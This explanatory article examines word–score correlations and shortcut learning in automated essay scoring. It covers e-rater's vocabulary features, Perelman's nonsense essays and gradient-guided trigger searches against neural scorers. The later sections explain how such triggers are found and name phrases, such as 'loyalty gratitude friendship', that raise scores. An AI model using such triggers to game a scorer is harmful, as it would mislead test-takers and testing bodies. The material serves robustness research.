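# Word–Score Correlations and Shortcut Learning in Automated Essay Scoring

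## How an essay scorer learns from scored essays

Automated essay scoring uses computer programs to predict the score a trained human rater would give an essay. Research on it began in the 1960s, and testing companies and school systems now use these programs, called essay scorers, either alongside a human rater or alone. Most essay scorers learn from examples. Raters first score a set of essays by hand, following a rubric (the written criteria for each score), and the program then adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions are close to the raters' scores.

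Some words appear mostly in high-scoring essays and others mostly in low-scoring ones, a pattern called word–score correlation. A scorer trained on these essays may learn to raise or lower its prediction when such a word appears, whether or not the essay has the quality the rubric describes. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. They also disagree about when it is a fault, because good writers do choose different words from weak ones.

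### The training objective

Write yᵢ for the human score of essay i and ŷᵢ for the program's prediction. Training usually means choosing the program's internal numbers so as to minimise the mean squared error over the n training essays:

L = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, give this squared error as a standard criterion for scoring spoken English, and many essay scorers use it too. A two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, notes that minimising squared error amounts to estimating a conditional expectation, which is the average score that raters would give an essay with a given text. The formula does not include the rubric, which affects training only through the raters who applied it. Any property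 of the text that helps to predict their scores will therefore lower the error, whether or not the rubric mentions it.

### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest scorers use features that people design, such as the number of words, the average sentence length or the share of distinct words. A regression then finds the feature weights that best reproduce the human scores. A well-known scorer of this kind is e-rater, from the American testing organisation ETS. The features stand in for qualities that a program cannot measure directly. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) gives the example of connectives such as "therefore", which serve as a proxy for the structure of an argument. Anyone with access to the weights can see which features raise a score. An individual word can affect the score only if it changes one of the features,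 though in some early systems these included word frequencies.

Neural scorers don't use a hand-built list of text properties. Developers usually start with a network such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of English by filling in missing words in a large body of text, and then fine-tune it by continuing its training on scored essays. For example, Ravindran and Choi added a small network to DeBERTa, a successor of BERT, to turn its numerical summary of an essay into a score between 1 and 6. They trained both parts together to minimise squared error. Developers don't specify which properties of the text such a scorer should use, and the ones it learns to use can't be read directly from its millions of parameters, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour or from calculations on its internals.

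A general-purpose language model can also score an essay without being trained for the task. The user gives it the rubric and the essay, perhaps with a few scored examples, and asks for a score. None of this changes the model's parameters.

Hand-built regressions and fine-tuned networks both learn from score labels. A general model given only a rubric does not, though its earlier training may still lead it to favour certain words. A system described as "LLM-based" may or may not have learned from score labels. Ravindran and Choi use the term for their fine-tuned DeBERTa, which did. So did the general language model that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained by reinforcement learning in *Beyond Score Prediction*, using a reward that falls as the predicted score moves away from the human one.

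### ASAP and PERSUADE 2.0

Most of the evidence comes from two public collections of student essays. The older one is from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition that the Hewlett Foundation sponsored in 2012. It contains 12,978 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, written in response to eight prompts (essay questions). Two of the prompts call for an argument, four for a response to a source text and two for a narrative. Each prompt has between 723 and 1,805 essays, and the average essay length ranges from about 150 to 650 words, depending on the prompt.

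The score scale differs by prompt. It runs from 0 to 3 on two prompts, 1 to 6 on another and 0 to 60 on the last, so a 3 can be the top mark or a middling one. Two raters scored each essay. As Uto describes, the official score is the sum of their ratings for some prompts and the lower or higher of the two for others. Researchers have commonly trained a separate scorer for each prompt. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) lists training sets of 434 to 1,083 essays under one such division. In a set that small, an uncommon word may appear in a handful of essays, and most of those can fall in one score band by chance.

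Scott Crossley and colleagues introduced PERSUADE 2.0, a larger and more uniform dataset, in *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*. It contains over 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, on 15 prompts, some with source texts and some without. All the essays have scores from 1 to 6. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (Ormerod, 2025) summarises the rubric, which is adapted from one for the SAT, the American college admission test. An essay at 5 or 6 needs a clear point of view, strong critical thinking with suitable evidence, coherent organisation, varied vocabulary and few errors. Vocabulary is therefore part of the construct (the ability a test sets out to measure), so it is harder to dismiss every word–score correlation as an accident.

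By Ormerod's figures, 32.2% of the essays have a score of 3 and only 3.4% have the top score of 6. That is roughly 880 essays, or about sixty per prompt if they were spread evenly. Some researchers now prefer newer data. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) describes the original ASAP set as arguably saturated and uses ASAP 2.0, an extension of the PERSUADE corpus, instead.

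### Quadratic weighted kappa

Researchers judge scorers mainly by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement between two sets of scores. Its formula is

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that received score i from the human and j from the machine, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the machine assigned the same scores at random. The fraction compares the observed squared disagreement with the squared disagreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

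Take four essays and three imaginary scorers:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Scorer A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Scorer B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Scorer C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Scorer A misses two of the four essays by one point each, so its average squared disagreement with the human is 0.5. Pairing every human score with every one of A's scores gives an average squared disagreement of 1.5, which is the level expected by chance. A's agreement score is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. Scorer B matches the human on three essays, one more than A, but its agreement score is lower because its one error is two points. Scorer C gives every essay the same mark, and its agreement score is 0.

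Uto calculates that two human raters on ASAP reach an average QWK of about 0.75 with each other. *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2024) reports that the best commercial system in the 2012 trials averaged 0.78 and the winner of the public competition 0.81. A machine can exceed the agreement between two raters without assessing essays better than either, because its target is usually a combination of both ratings, and averaging two ratings cancels some of their individual error.

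Training on human scores makes a large difference to these figures. Jin and colleagues tested two general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, on the ASAP essays without training them on any. Their average QWK was 0.43 and 0.45, which rose to 0.47 and 0.51 when the models were asked to explain why an essay did not deserve the next lower score. Jin and colleagues' own system, a much smaller model trained on the human scores, reached 0.80. Part of the gap arose because both general models systematically scored too low. A model that has seen no scored essays has little information about how generous a particular group of raters was, so the low QWK is weak evidence that such models misjudge which essays are better.

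### Shortcut learning

High agreement does not show how a scorer arrives at its predictions. Machine-learning researchers have found this problem in other fields too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. One example is a network that recognises cows in ordinary photographs but fails when the cow is on a beach, because it relied on the grass.

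They also built a small demonstration in which a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once they removed the link between shape and position. It had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about what they looked like. At least three rules fitted the original pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same sort could not have distinguished these rules.

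Testing on held-out essays from the same prompts has the same limitation. Researchers typically set aside some essays on each prompt, train on the rest and compute QWK on the held-out essays. This exposes a scorer that has only memorised chance patterns in its training essays, because those patterns do not recur. But a word that correlates with high scores throughout the collection does so in both parts, so rewarding that word improves the scorer's agreement with the raters.

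Suppose a prompt asks whether a town should protect its woodland, and 1,000 students have written essays with scores from 1 to 6. Fifty of them use the word "stewardship". Forty of those fifty scored 5 or 6, and the fifty average 5, while the other 950 average 3. A program with no information about an essay would minimise its mean squared error by predicting the overall mean, 3.1, every time. If it can check only for "stewardship", it does best by predicting 5 when the word is present and 3 when it is absent, which lowers the error by 0.19. A real scorer has many other cues, so the word helps only to the extent that it explains score differences those cues don't. If it explains any, squared-error training favours using it.

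This arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for the correlation. The students who wrote "stewardship" may have argued well about what one generation owes the next, or one strong class may have learned the word from its teacher. A scorer that rewards the argument and a scorer that rewards the word could earn nearly the same QWK on held-out essays. Their predictions differ when somebody adds "stewardship" to the last line of a poor essay, but the training set contains almost no essays like that for the scorer to learn from.

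*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a spurious correlation as a link in the data between the target and a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation, so the two need separate evidence. Counting "stewardship" in high-scored essays can therefore show that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular scorer uses it. The survey also explains why models often learn shortcuts. Training supplies inputs and labels but no account of how to get from one to the other, and models tend to rely on features that are less noisy or easier to learn than the intended ones. The presence of a word is among the easiest features to learn from a text.

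Gao and colleagues use a more practical criterion, which requires no specially altered test material. They diagnose a shortcut when a model's predictions correlate much more strongly with a simple feature than human scores do. They study speaking time in an oral test, which is similar to the essay-length problem, but the comparison works for any feature a computer can count. Human scores contain random error, which weakens their correlation with everything, including real signs of quality. An ideal scorer without that error would therefore track a legitimate feature somewhat more closely than the raters do, so only a gap well beyond this suggests over-reliance.

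### Two meanings of "trigger word"

A "trigger word" can be a word that correlates with scores in the data, or one found by searching for inputs that change a model's output. Ravindran and Choi's procedure finds the first kind. They divided the PERSUADE training essays into a high group (scores 4 to 6) and a low group (1 to 3), then ranked words by how much more likely they were to appear in one group than in the other. The high list includes "dependence", "theatre" and "extracurriculars", and the low list consists largely of misspellings such as "presendent" and "negitive". The ranking uses only the essays and their scores, so it doesn't depend on any scoring model.

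The search method comes from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They looked for short word sequences that push a model towards a chosen output when attached to any input. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and uses the model's gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to small changes in the input. From these it estimates which replacement words would move the predictions furthest over a batch of examples, substitutes them and repeats. The search produced "zoning tapping fiennes" when run against a classifier of film reviews with openly positive and negative words excluded. Putting those three words in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

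This procedure does not count how often a word accompanies a label in the training data. The words it finds may reflect such a correlation or some quirk of the model. Wallace and colleagues report that in one of their tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the triggers matched known biases in the dataset. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, applied the same search to scorers trained on ASAP and had to calculate separately how often the words it found occurred with particular scores. The term "trigger" is most useful when it covers only words shown to change a scorer's output whatever the surrounding essay. Whether such a word also correlates with scores in the training data, and whether a correlated word affects the scorer, are separate questions.

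## The view that word–score correlations are legitimate evidence of quality

Some developers have deliberately built word–score correlations into essay scorers. Researchers at ETS, the organisation behind e-rater, compared a new essay's vocabulary with that of essays that raters had already scored, and used the result as one component of the score. They regarded word choice as part of good writing, so a program that ignored it would miss part of an essay's quality.

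### Trins and proxes

The reasoning goes back to Ellis Page, who developed the first automated essay scorer in the 1960s. Page used "trin" for an intrinsic quality that examiners care about, such as diction, and "prox" for a measurable feature that approximates it. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes Page's original example. A student with better diction will probably use rarer words. Computers could not judge whether a word suited its context, but they could calculate the share of an essay's words missing from a list of common ones, and that share could serve as a prox for diction.

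A prox only has to rise and fall with the quality it stands for across the essays that the program scores, and it need not be part of that quality. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes how developers usually chose proxes by searching a few hundred scored essays on one prompt for the measurements that best predicted the scores.

Attali and Burstein thought this left too much to the data. A feature could matter a lot on one prompt and not at all on another, or raise scores in one model and lower them in the next. They also pointed out that a program that measured only essay length could agree with raters almost as well as raters agree with each other, but would clearly not be valid. The first e-rater had used more than 60 features. Their version had ten, each linked to a recognisable dimension of writing, and experts could set the weights. So even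 researchers who relied on proxes did not accept every predictive feature as fair evidence.

### Content vector analysis in e-rater

Two of the ten features measured vocabulary specific to the prompt. They relied on the assumption that good essays on a prompt resemble each other in word choice, and that poor essays also resemble each other. E-rater measured this resemblance with content vector analysis, a technique from document retrieval.

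The program starts by grouping the training essays by score and removing some function words, such as "the". It then gives each remaining word i a weight at each score point s:

Wᵢₛ = (Fᵢₛ / MaxFₛ) × log(N / Nᵢ)

Fᵢₛ is how often the word occurs in essays with score s, and MaxFₛ is the count for the most frequent word in those essays. N is the number of training essays, and Nᵢ is the number that contain the word. The logarithm reduces the influence of words that most students use. With 600 training essays and base-10 logarithms, a word found in every essay has a factor of log 1, or 0, and so has no influence, while a word found in only six has a factor of log 100, or 2.

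The weights for one score point form a vector, which is simply a list with one number per word. The program makes a similar vector for the new essay from the word counts in that essay, and then calculates the cosine between the essay's vector and each score point's vector:

cos = Σ WᵢWᵢₛ / (√ΣWᵢ² × √ΣWᵢₛ²)

The cosine is 0 if the two vectors have no weighted words in common and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions. Only the proportions matter, so a student can't raise the cosine by writing the same essay twice.

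On a scale of 1 to 6, this produces six cosines. Suppose one essay's cosines are 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16, 0.15 and 0.12. The first vocabulary feature is the score point with the highest cosine, here 4. The second is the cosine with the top-scoring essays, here 0.12.

Both features do correlate with human scores, though much less than length does. *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (Attali and Burstein, 2004), a conference paper on an earlier version, gives figures for ten groups of essays, from American school grades 6 to 12 and two admission or language tests. The correlation was between 0.31 and 0.58 for similarity to the top-scoring essays, between 0.07 and 0.42 for the best-matching score point, and between 0.71 and 0.83 for the number of words.

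The 2006 analysis covered more than 25,000 essays on 64 prompts. The two vocabulary features made up an average of 15% of the weight in the scoring formula. When Attali and Burstein left both out, agreement with human raters stayed about the same. They concluded that once a program measures structure well, the specific words add little. This result makes it harder to argue that e-rater depended on a list of favoured words, but it also weakens the case for including vocabulary features.

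### Differential word use

Attali (2011), in *A Differential Word Use Measure for Content Analysis in Automated Essay Scoring*, proposed a simpler measure. It finds the difference between a word's relative frequency in high-scored essays and its relative frequency in low-scored ones, then averages these differences over all the words in the essay. A patent application, *Computer-Implemented Systems and Methods for Determining Content Analysis Metrics for Constructed Responses*, gives the formula, in which the relative frequencies are logarithms:

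dᵢ = log(fᵢₕ / f.ₕ) − log(fᵢₗ / f.ₗ)

Here fᵢₕ is the number of times word i occurs in the high-scored essays and f.ₕ is the total number of words in those essays. The other two terms are the same counts for the low-scored essays. For an essay of n words, the measure is

DWU = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

One example is a prompt about protecting woodland, with 20,000 words of high-scored essays and 10,000 words of low-scored ones. The values below use base-2 logarithms, so each doubling of the ratio adds 1.

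| Word | Uses in high-scored essays | Uses in low-scored essays | Ratio of relative frequencies | dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| habitat | 40 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| trees | 200 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| stuff | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | −1 |

"Trees" occurs twice as many times in the high-scoring essays, but those essays contain twice as much text, so its value is 0. "Stuff" occurs the same number of times in both groups, so after the same adjustment for length its value is −1. An essay consisting of just these three words would have a DWU of (2 + 0 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The positive result means the essay's vocabulary is more typical of high-scoring essays.

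Averaging limits the effect of any one word. In a 300-word essay, replacing a neutral word with "habitat" raises the measure by only 2/300, or about 0.007. A writer would need fifty such replacements to raise it by 0.33.

The formula ignores how many occurrences a value is based on. A word used eight times in the high-scored essays and once in the low-scored ones would also get a 2, though from nine occurrences instead of 45. If a word never occurs in one of the groups, the formula gives no finite value, so the developer has to leave the word out or add a small number to the counts. Like content vector analysis, the measure ignores word order, so shuffling an essay's words would not change its result.

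Attali calculated the measure at the prompt level, using training essays on the same prompt, and at the task level, using essays on many prompts for the same writing task, such as the issue essay in the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Across four tasks from the GRE and TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the task-level measure strongly predicted human scores. Of e-rater's features that were not prompt-specific, only essay length did better. The prompt-level measure could replace the content vector features, although *A Differential N-gram Use Measure for Automated Essay Scoring* (2021) found that a single-word version predicted scores less well on new essays than on its training essays.

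The task-level result supports treating word–score correlations as evidence of quality. If a word is more common in good essays on many different prompts, the reason can't be that one class learned it before writing on one topic. The word could still be fashionable among well-taught students, though.

### The case for counting words

The argument starts from rubrics, which often make vocabulary part of the construct, as the PERSUADE rubric does. They also ask for relevant content, and a subject is hard to discuss in depth without its terms. A student who explains how cutting down a forest affects the animals in it will probably write "habitat".

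The same patent application gives an example of a word–score correlation with a known cause. In some TOEFL tasks, test-takers read a passage, listen to a recording and then write about both. Essays that share many words with the reading passage tend to get lower scores, because a writer can copy from the passage without understanding it. Essays that share many words with the recording tend to get higher scores, because the writer must have heard and understood those words to use them.

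There is also some evidence that proxes as a whole capture real writing ability. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, summarise a study that compared the GRE essay scores of about 1,700 prospective graduate students from 26 American colleges and universities with other indicators of how well they wrote. E-rater's scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the marks that trained raters gave to samples of the students' coursework, against 0.31 for a single human rater's scores. The correlations with grades in writing-intensive courses were 0.27 for e-rater and 0.29 for the human rater. E-rater did slightly worse on both comparisons, but it was clearly measuring something beyond the test itself.

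Attali and Burstein also studied almost 2,000 school students who had each written two essays on different prompts. The two e-rater scores for a student were more consistent than two scores from a single human rater. After correcting for random error, they estimated a near-perfect correlation between e-rater's scores and human scores.

Neither study isolates the contribution of individual words. Consistency across prompts is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a student who habitually writes long essays would get consistent scores from a program that only counted words. More importantly, both studies used ordinary essays, and no one had been asked to tailor their writing to the program.

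### Attempts to exploit the features

Supporters of automated scoring recognised this limitation early. In 2006, Attali and Burstein listed a "defensive" objection, which they attributed to Page and a co-author, that an automated scorer may succeed only with essays written in good faith. They knew of one published study that had tested this directly, and they called for more.

That study, *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), invited experts on writing and language processing, among others, to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human raters scored the same essays. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, the experts succeeded with 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high, but with only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low. The asymmetry makes sense if the program adds up proxes, because a writer can put in as many as they like but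 would find it difficult to write a good essay without them.

The most effective trick had little to do with vocabulary: some writers repeated the same paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with a slightly different first sentence. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that other writers also fooled the program with sophisticated words and phrases that signal the structure of an argument. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might give inaccurate results if a high-stakes test used it as the only scorer.

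ETS responded by adding flags that send repetitive essays to human raters. It also restricted e-rater's role. According to Wendler and Bridgeman in 2014, e-rater only checked the score from one human rater on the GRE. If the two disagreed, a second person read the essay, and the final score always came from people. By 2020, however, the final score was the average of the human score and e-rater's when the two closely agreed, according to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes.

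Later researchers altered existing answers automatically to measure the effect of each trick. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) tested three open-source programs that had done well in a competition on scoring short answers. They lengthened the answers, added words from the question, or added general academic words. The effect could not be predicted from a program's design alone. As Cahill and colleagues summarise the results, some of these simple changes had a large effect, which varied greatly from one program to another.

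A related ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), shows how to run such a test. The procedure scores every answer before and after a change and takes the average difference, called the score lift. In the patent's example, the inventors tested three scoring programs on ten prompts. They repeated each answer up to twice, added up to 30 words from the prompt and up to 30 academic words, and combined these changes. On four of the prompts, the best combination raised one program's scores by more than a point on average. Repeating the answer twice, with no other change, raised that program's scores by 0.18 points, so most of the gain on those prompts probably came from the added words or from their interaction with length. The programs were short-answer scorers, which look for particular content, so these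 results can't be applied directly to essays.

In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) took real GRE essays and replaced up to 5% of the words, chosen at random, with longer and rarer synonyms, to imitate a test-taker who memorises a list of impressive substitutes. Cahill and colleagues report that between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score, and only a fraction of the scores went up.

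Perelman objects that replacing 5% of the words changes only ten words in a 200-word essay. A rough calculation supports him. In Attali and Burstein's 2004 data, the average word length was 4.5 letters, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between essays. If each substitute is four letters longer than the original, replacing 5% of the words raises the average by 0.2 letters, which is less than half a standard deviation on one feature among many. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few impressive words won't do much for an essay's score, but it provides little evidence about a writer who uses them throughout.

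### Perelman's nonsense essays

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates wrote a program called BABEL. It takes up to three keywords and generates an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense full of rare words. One of its sentences reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The group based the design largely on the published description of e-rater's features and took four weeks to write the program.

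Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to an ETS practice site for the GRE. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit of 1,000. Length therefore accounts for some of the result, and the experiment can't show how much the vocabulary contributed. It does show that a meaningless text with the right measurable features could get full marks.

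Perelman compares proxes to a home library. Full shelves suggest that the owner is well read, but interior decorators can buy books by the foot.

Cahill and colleagues replied for ETS that no student is likely to write anything as incoherent as a BABEL essay in an examination. They built a detector for BABEL essays, and a newer version of e-rater included a measure of coherence. Perelman answered that students could never use BABEL in an examination, so detecting its output did not address the real danger, which was that students would learn the tactics behind it, such as padding and memorised rare words. He also noted that, by ETS's own figures, the newer e-rater still gave almost all BABEL essays a 5 on a task that involved comparing two sources.

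BABEL and the synonym experiment both relied mainly on word rarity and word length as general proxies for vocabulary. The features that Cahill and colleagues list for the e-rater versions they used include neither of the content vector features. These tests are therefore indirect evidence about a scorer that learns particular words from scored essays. Such a scorer could be harder to exploit because a test-taker would have to know which words it had learned, though coaching schools can also study high-scoring essays to look for them.

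Some evidence suggests that coaching already affects scores. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. They found no such gap for other Asian countries, or for Taiwan, where test-takers speak the same language. In a passage that Perelman quotes, ETS researchers suggest that coaching schools in mainland China may have students memorise long stretches of well-written text, which a human rater would recognise as somewhat off topic but e-rater would not. However, other ETS research suggested that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors and gave too much credit for length, which could produce part of the gap without coaching.

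The differential word use formula shows what happens when coaching works. Suppose a coaching school tells weaker students to write "habitat", and its frequency in low-scored essays rises from 5 to 20 per 10,000 words. The word is now equally common in low- and high-scored essays, so its value falls from 2 to 0. "Habitat" stops being valid evidence once students write it because they know it counts, rather than because they have something to say about habitats. A scorer trained on the older essays, which contain no sign of this change, will still use a value of 2 and will overrate everyone who took the advice until its developers retrain it.

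## The view that trained scorers turn these correlations into shortcuts

Some researchers argue that a neural scorer learns word values like those in the differential word use formula from its training essays, though no one gives it a list. In their view, the scorer learns which words go with high or low scores, then counts those words toward the score of any essay, even one that uses them badly.

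Singla and colleagues argued for this view in detail in 2021. They tested neural scorers for two faults: oversensitivity, where a small change to the essay changes the score a lot, and overstability, where a large change to the essay changes the score little. A scorer that relies on a few words can have both faults. If it checked only for "stewardship", deleting half of the other words would not change its score, but adding "stewardship" to a poor essay would raise the score sharply.

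Singla and colleagues concluded that the scorers they tested worked much like "bag-of-words" models, which respond to the words in an essay but not to how those words fit together.

### The scorers they tested

The experiments covered three scorers, with 100 essays from each of the eight ASAP prompts. SkipFlow, from 2018, has features designed to capture an essay's coherence. A memory network from 2017 stores some human-scored essays at each score point and uses them to score new ones. Singla and colleagues built the third scorer by feeding BERT's numerical summary of an essay into a single layer that outputs a score. The average QWK was 0.76 for SkipFlow, 0.78 for the memory network and 0.74 for the BERT-based scorer.

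They also tried fine-tuning BERT, which made no significant difference, so the main version seems to have left BERT's parameters unchanged. That version is therefore a limited guide to later scorers, whose developers usually fine-tune the whole network.

### Integrated gradients

Singla and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out which words a score depended on. This method gives each word a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to the predicted score.

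The method starts from a baseline with no content, in this case an input of zeros that stands for an empty essay. It then moves from the baseline to the real essay in small steps, as if fading the words in, and measures at each step how strongly the score responds to each part of the input. If F is the scorer, x the essay and b the baseline, the attribution of input i is

IGᵢ(x, b) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

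Here α runs from 0 (the empty essay) to 1 (the full essay). The derivative is the rate at which the score changes with xᵢ, and the integral averages that rate over the path. Multiplying by xᵢ − bᵢ scales the average by how far the input moved. A scorer represents each word as a list of numbers, so a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers. The attributions of all the words add up to F(x) − F(b), which is the essay's score if the empty essay gets 0.

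Suppose a scorer gives an essay 2 points for containing "habitat" and 2 more if it also contains "destroyed". If h and d are 1 when "habitat" and "destroyed" are present and 0 when they are absent, the score is F = 2h + 2hd, and an essay with both words scores 4. As h and d increase together from 0 to 1, the rate of change for "habitat" is 2 + 2d, which rises from 2 to 4 and averages 3. The rate for "destroyed" is 2h, which rises from 0 to 2 and averages 1. The attributions are therefore 3 for "habitat" and 1 for "destroyed".

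However, deleting "habitat" from this essay would remove all 4 points, and deleting "destroyed" would remove 2. When a combination of words earns points, the method divides those points among the words. A high attribution therefore doesn't show that a word would add the same number of points to another essay, or that the scorer ignores context.

### What the attributions showed

The three scorers produced very different patterns. These are the results for prompt 2, which asks whether libraries should remove offensive material:

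| Scorer | Where the attributions fell | Some words with positive attributions | Some words with negative attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | First 30% of the essay | of, offensive, movies, censorship | the, i, to |
| Memory network | Whole essay | to, of, are, children | shelves, libraries, music |
| BERT-based | Mostly on markers that BERT adds to the text | the, to, and, was | i, said, a, time |

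SkipFlow came closest to having fixed word values. In one essay, "books" and "magazines" had negative attributions wherever they occurred, while "materials" and "censored" had positive ones. In the memory network, the same word could have a positive attribution in one essay and a negative one in another, which could not happen if the network only added up fixed word values. Its response to a word must depend on the rest of the essay, even if only on which other words it contains.

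The evidence for overstability came mainly from deleting words, starting with those with the lowest attributions. The BERT-based scorer kept at least 95% of its original QWK after a quarter of the words were deleted, and the other two tolerated larger cuts. Singla and colleagues estimated that the scorers needed only 30% to 50% of the words. Shuffling the sentences or words also changed the scores little.

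Two tables in their appendix give conflicting results for what should be the same test, which makes the deletion results less certain. In one, keeping the 80% of words with the highest attributions raised about two-thirds of SkipFlow's scores on prompt 7, by an average of 3.5% of the scale. In the other, removing the 20% with the lowest attributions lowered 96% of the scores by an average of 11% of the scale.

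In another experiment, Singla and colleagues substituted near-synonyms for the 10% of words with the highest attributions and the 10% with the lowest. Scores changed by an average of 9.8% for SkipFlow, 3% for the BERT-based scorer and 2.4% for the memory network. They interpreted these results as a failure to detect changes in meaning, since "this exercise requires cleverness" is a different claim from "this exercise requires agility". But if a scorer rewarded one particular word, replacing it with a near-synonym should change the score. The small changes suggest that these scorers responded to groups of related words, which is closer to assessing content than rewarding specific words would be.

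The attributions also did not support the idea that obscure vocabulary raises scores. In nonsense essays from Perelman's BABEL program, rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" had negative attributions, while more common words such as "celebration" and "demonstration" had positive ones. Perelman's results came from e-rater, which has features for vocabulary level. School essays probably contain very few examples of "legerdemain", so a neural scorer trained on them would have little basis for learning to reward it.

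### How the trigger search works

For the oversensitivity experiments, Singla and colleagues used the gradient-guided search that Wallace and colleagues developed. With an essay scorer, the goal of the search is to reduce a loss L, which shrinks as the predicted scores for a batch of essays get closer to the score the attacker wants.

Running the scorer with every word in the vocabulary at every position would take too long, so the program first estimates the effect of each replacement. If e is the list of numbers for the current word and e′ the list for a possible replacement, the estimated change in the loss is

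(e′ − e)ᵀ ∇L

where ∇L is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the current word's numbers. In other words, the program multiplies the change in each number by the loss's sensitivity to that number, then adds up the results.

Suppose each word has two numbers. "The" is (1, 1), "gratitude" is (3, 0), "stuff" is (0, 2), and the gradient is (−0.1, 0.05). Replacing "the" with "gratitude" changes the numbers by 2 and −1, so the estimated change in the loss is −0.2 − 0.05, or −0.25. Replacing it with "stuff" gives 0.1 + 0.05, or 0.15. "Gratitude" is therefore the better candidate if the attacker wants higher scores.

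These estimates are reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word can be a large change. The program therefore runs the scorer with the most promising candidates at each position, keeps the combinations that actually reduce the loss most, and repeats.

Searching for triggers requires access to the scorer's gradients, but once someone has found a trigger, any test-taker can copy it into an essay without that access. Singla and colleagues compare triggers to cheat codes for this reason.

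### How often the triggers worked

In the best-known example, adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay tested on prompt 5. The average rise was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two points on that prompt's scale of 0 to 4, so the essays must have started, on average, no higher than the middle of the scale. Another trigger, "grandkids auditory auditory", lowered 97% of SkipFlow's scores on prompt 2 by an average of 0.3.

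In their introduction, Singla and colleagues describe changing a score by 50% by adding three words to a 350-word essay. Their example of a change that size comes from prompt 5, where essays average about 150 words, so the added words made up about 2% of the text, compared with less than 1% of a 350-word essay.

They report full results for five of the eight prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of essays whose score rose with a three-word trigger designed to raise scores, followed by the percentage whose score fell with one designed to lower them.

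| Scorer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 6 | Prompt 7 | Prompt 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | 68 / 43 | 100 / 14 | 86 / 40 | 56 / 81 | 43 / 75 |
| BERT-based | 71 / 53 | 89 / 31 | 66 / 27 | 55 / 77 | 46 / 61 |
| Memory network | 67 / 38 | 89 / 15 | 86 / 40 | 60 / 80 | 41 / 70 |

These figures are much lower than those in the paper's text. Singla and colleagues write that three words can raise or lower the scores of about 99% of essays, and elsewhere that triggers of three or five words succeed more than 95% of the time. In the table, the three-word triggers for raising scores worked on 41% to 100% of essays, averaging 68%, and only one of the 15 results is above 95%. The triggers for lowering scores worked on an average of 50% of essays.

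Longer triggers did better. With 20 words, the averages were 88% for raising scores and 68% for lowering them, but adding 20 words to a 150-word essay is no longer a small change.

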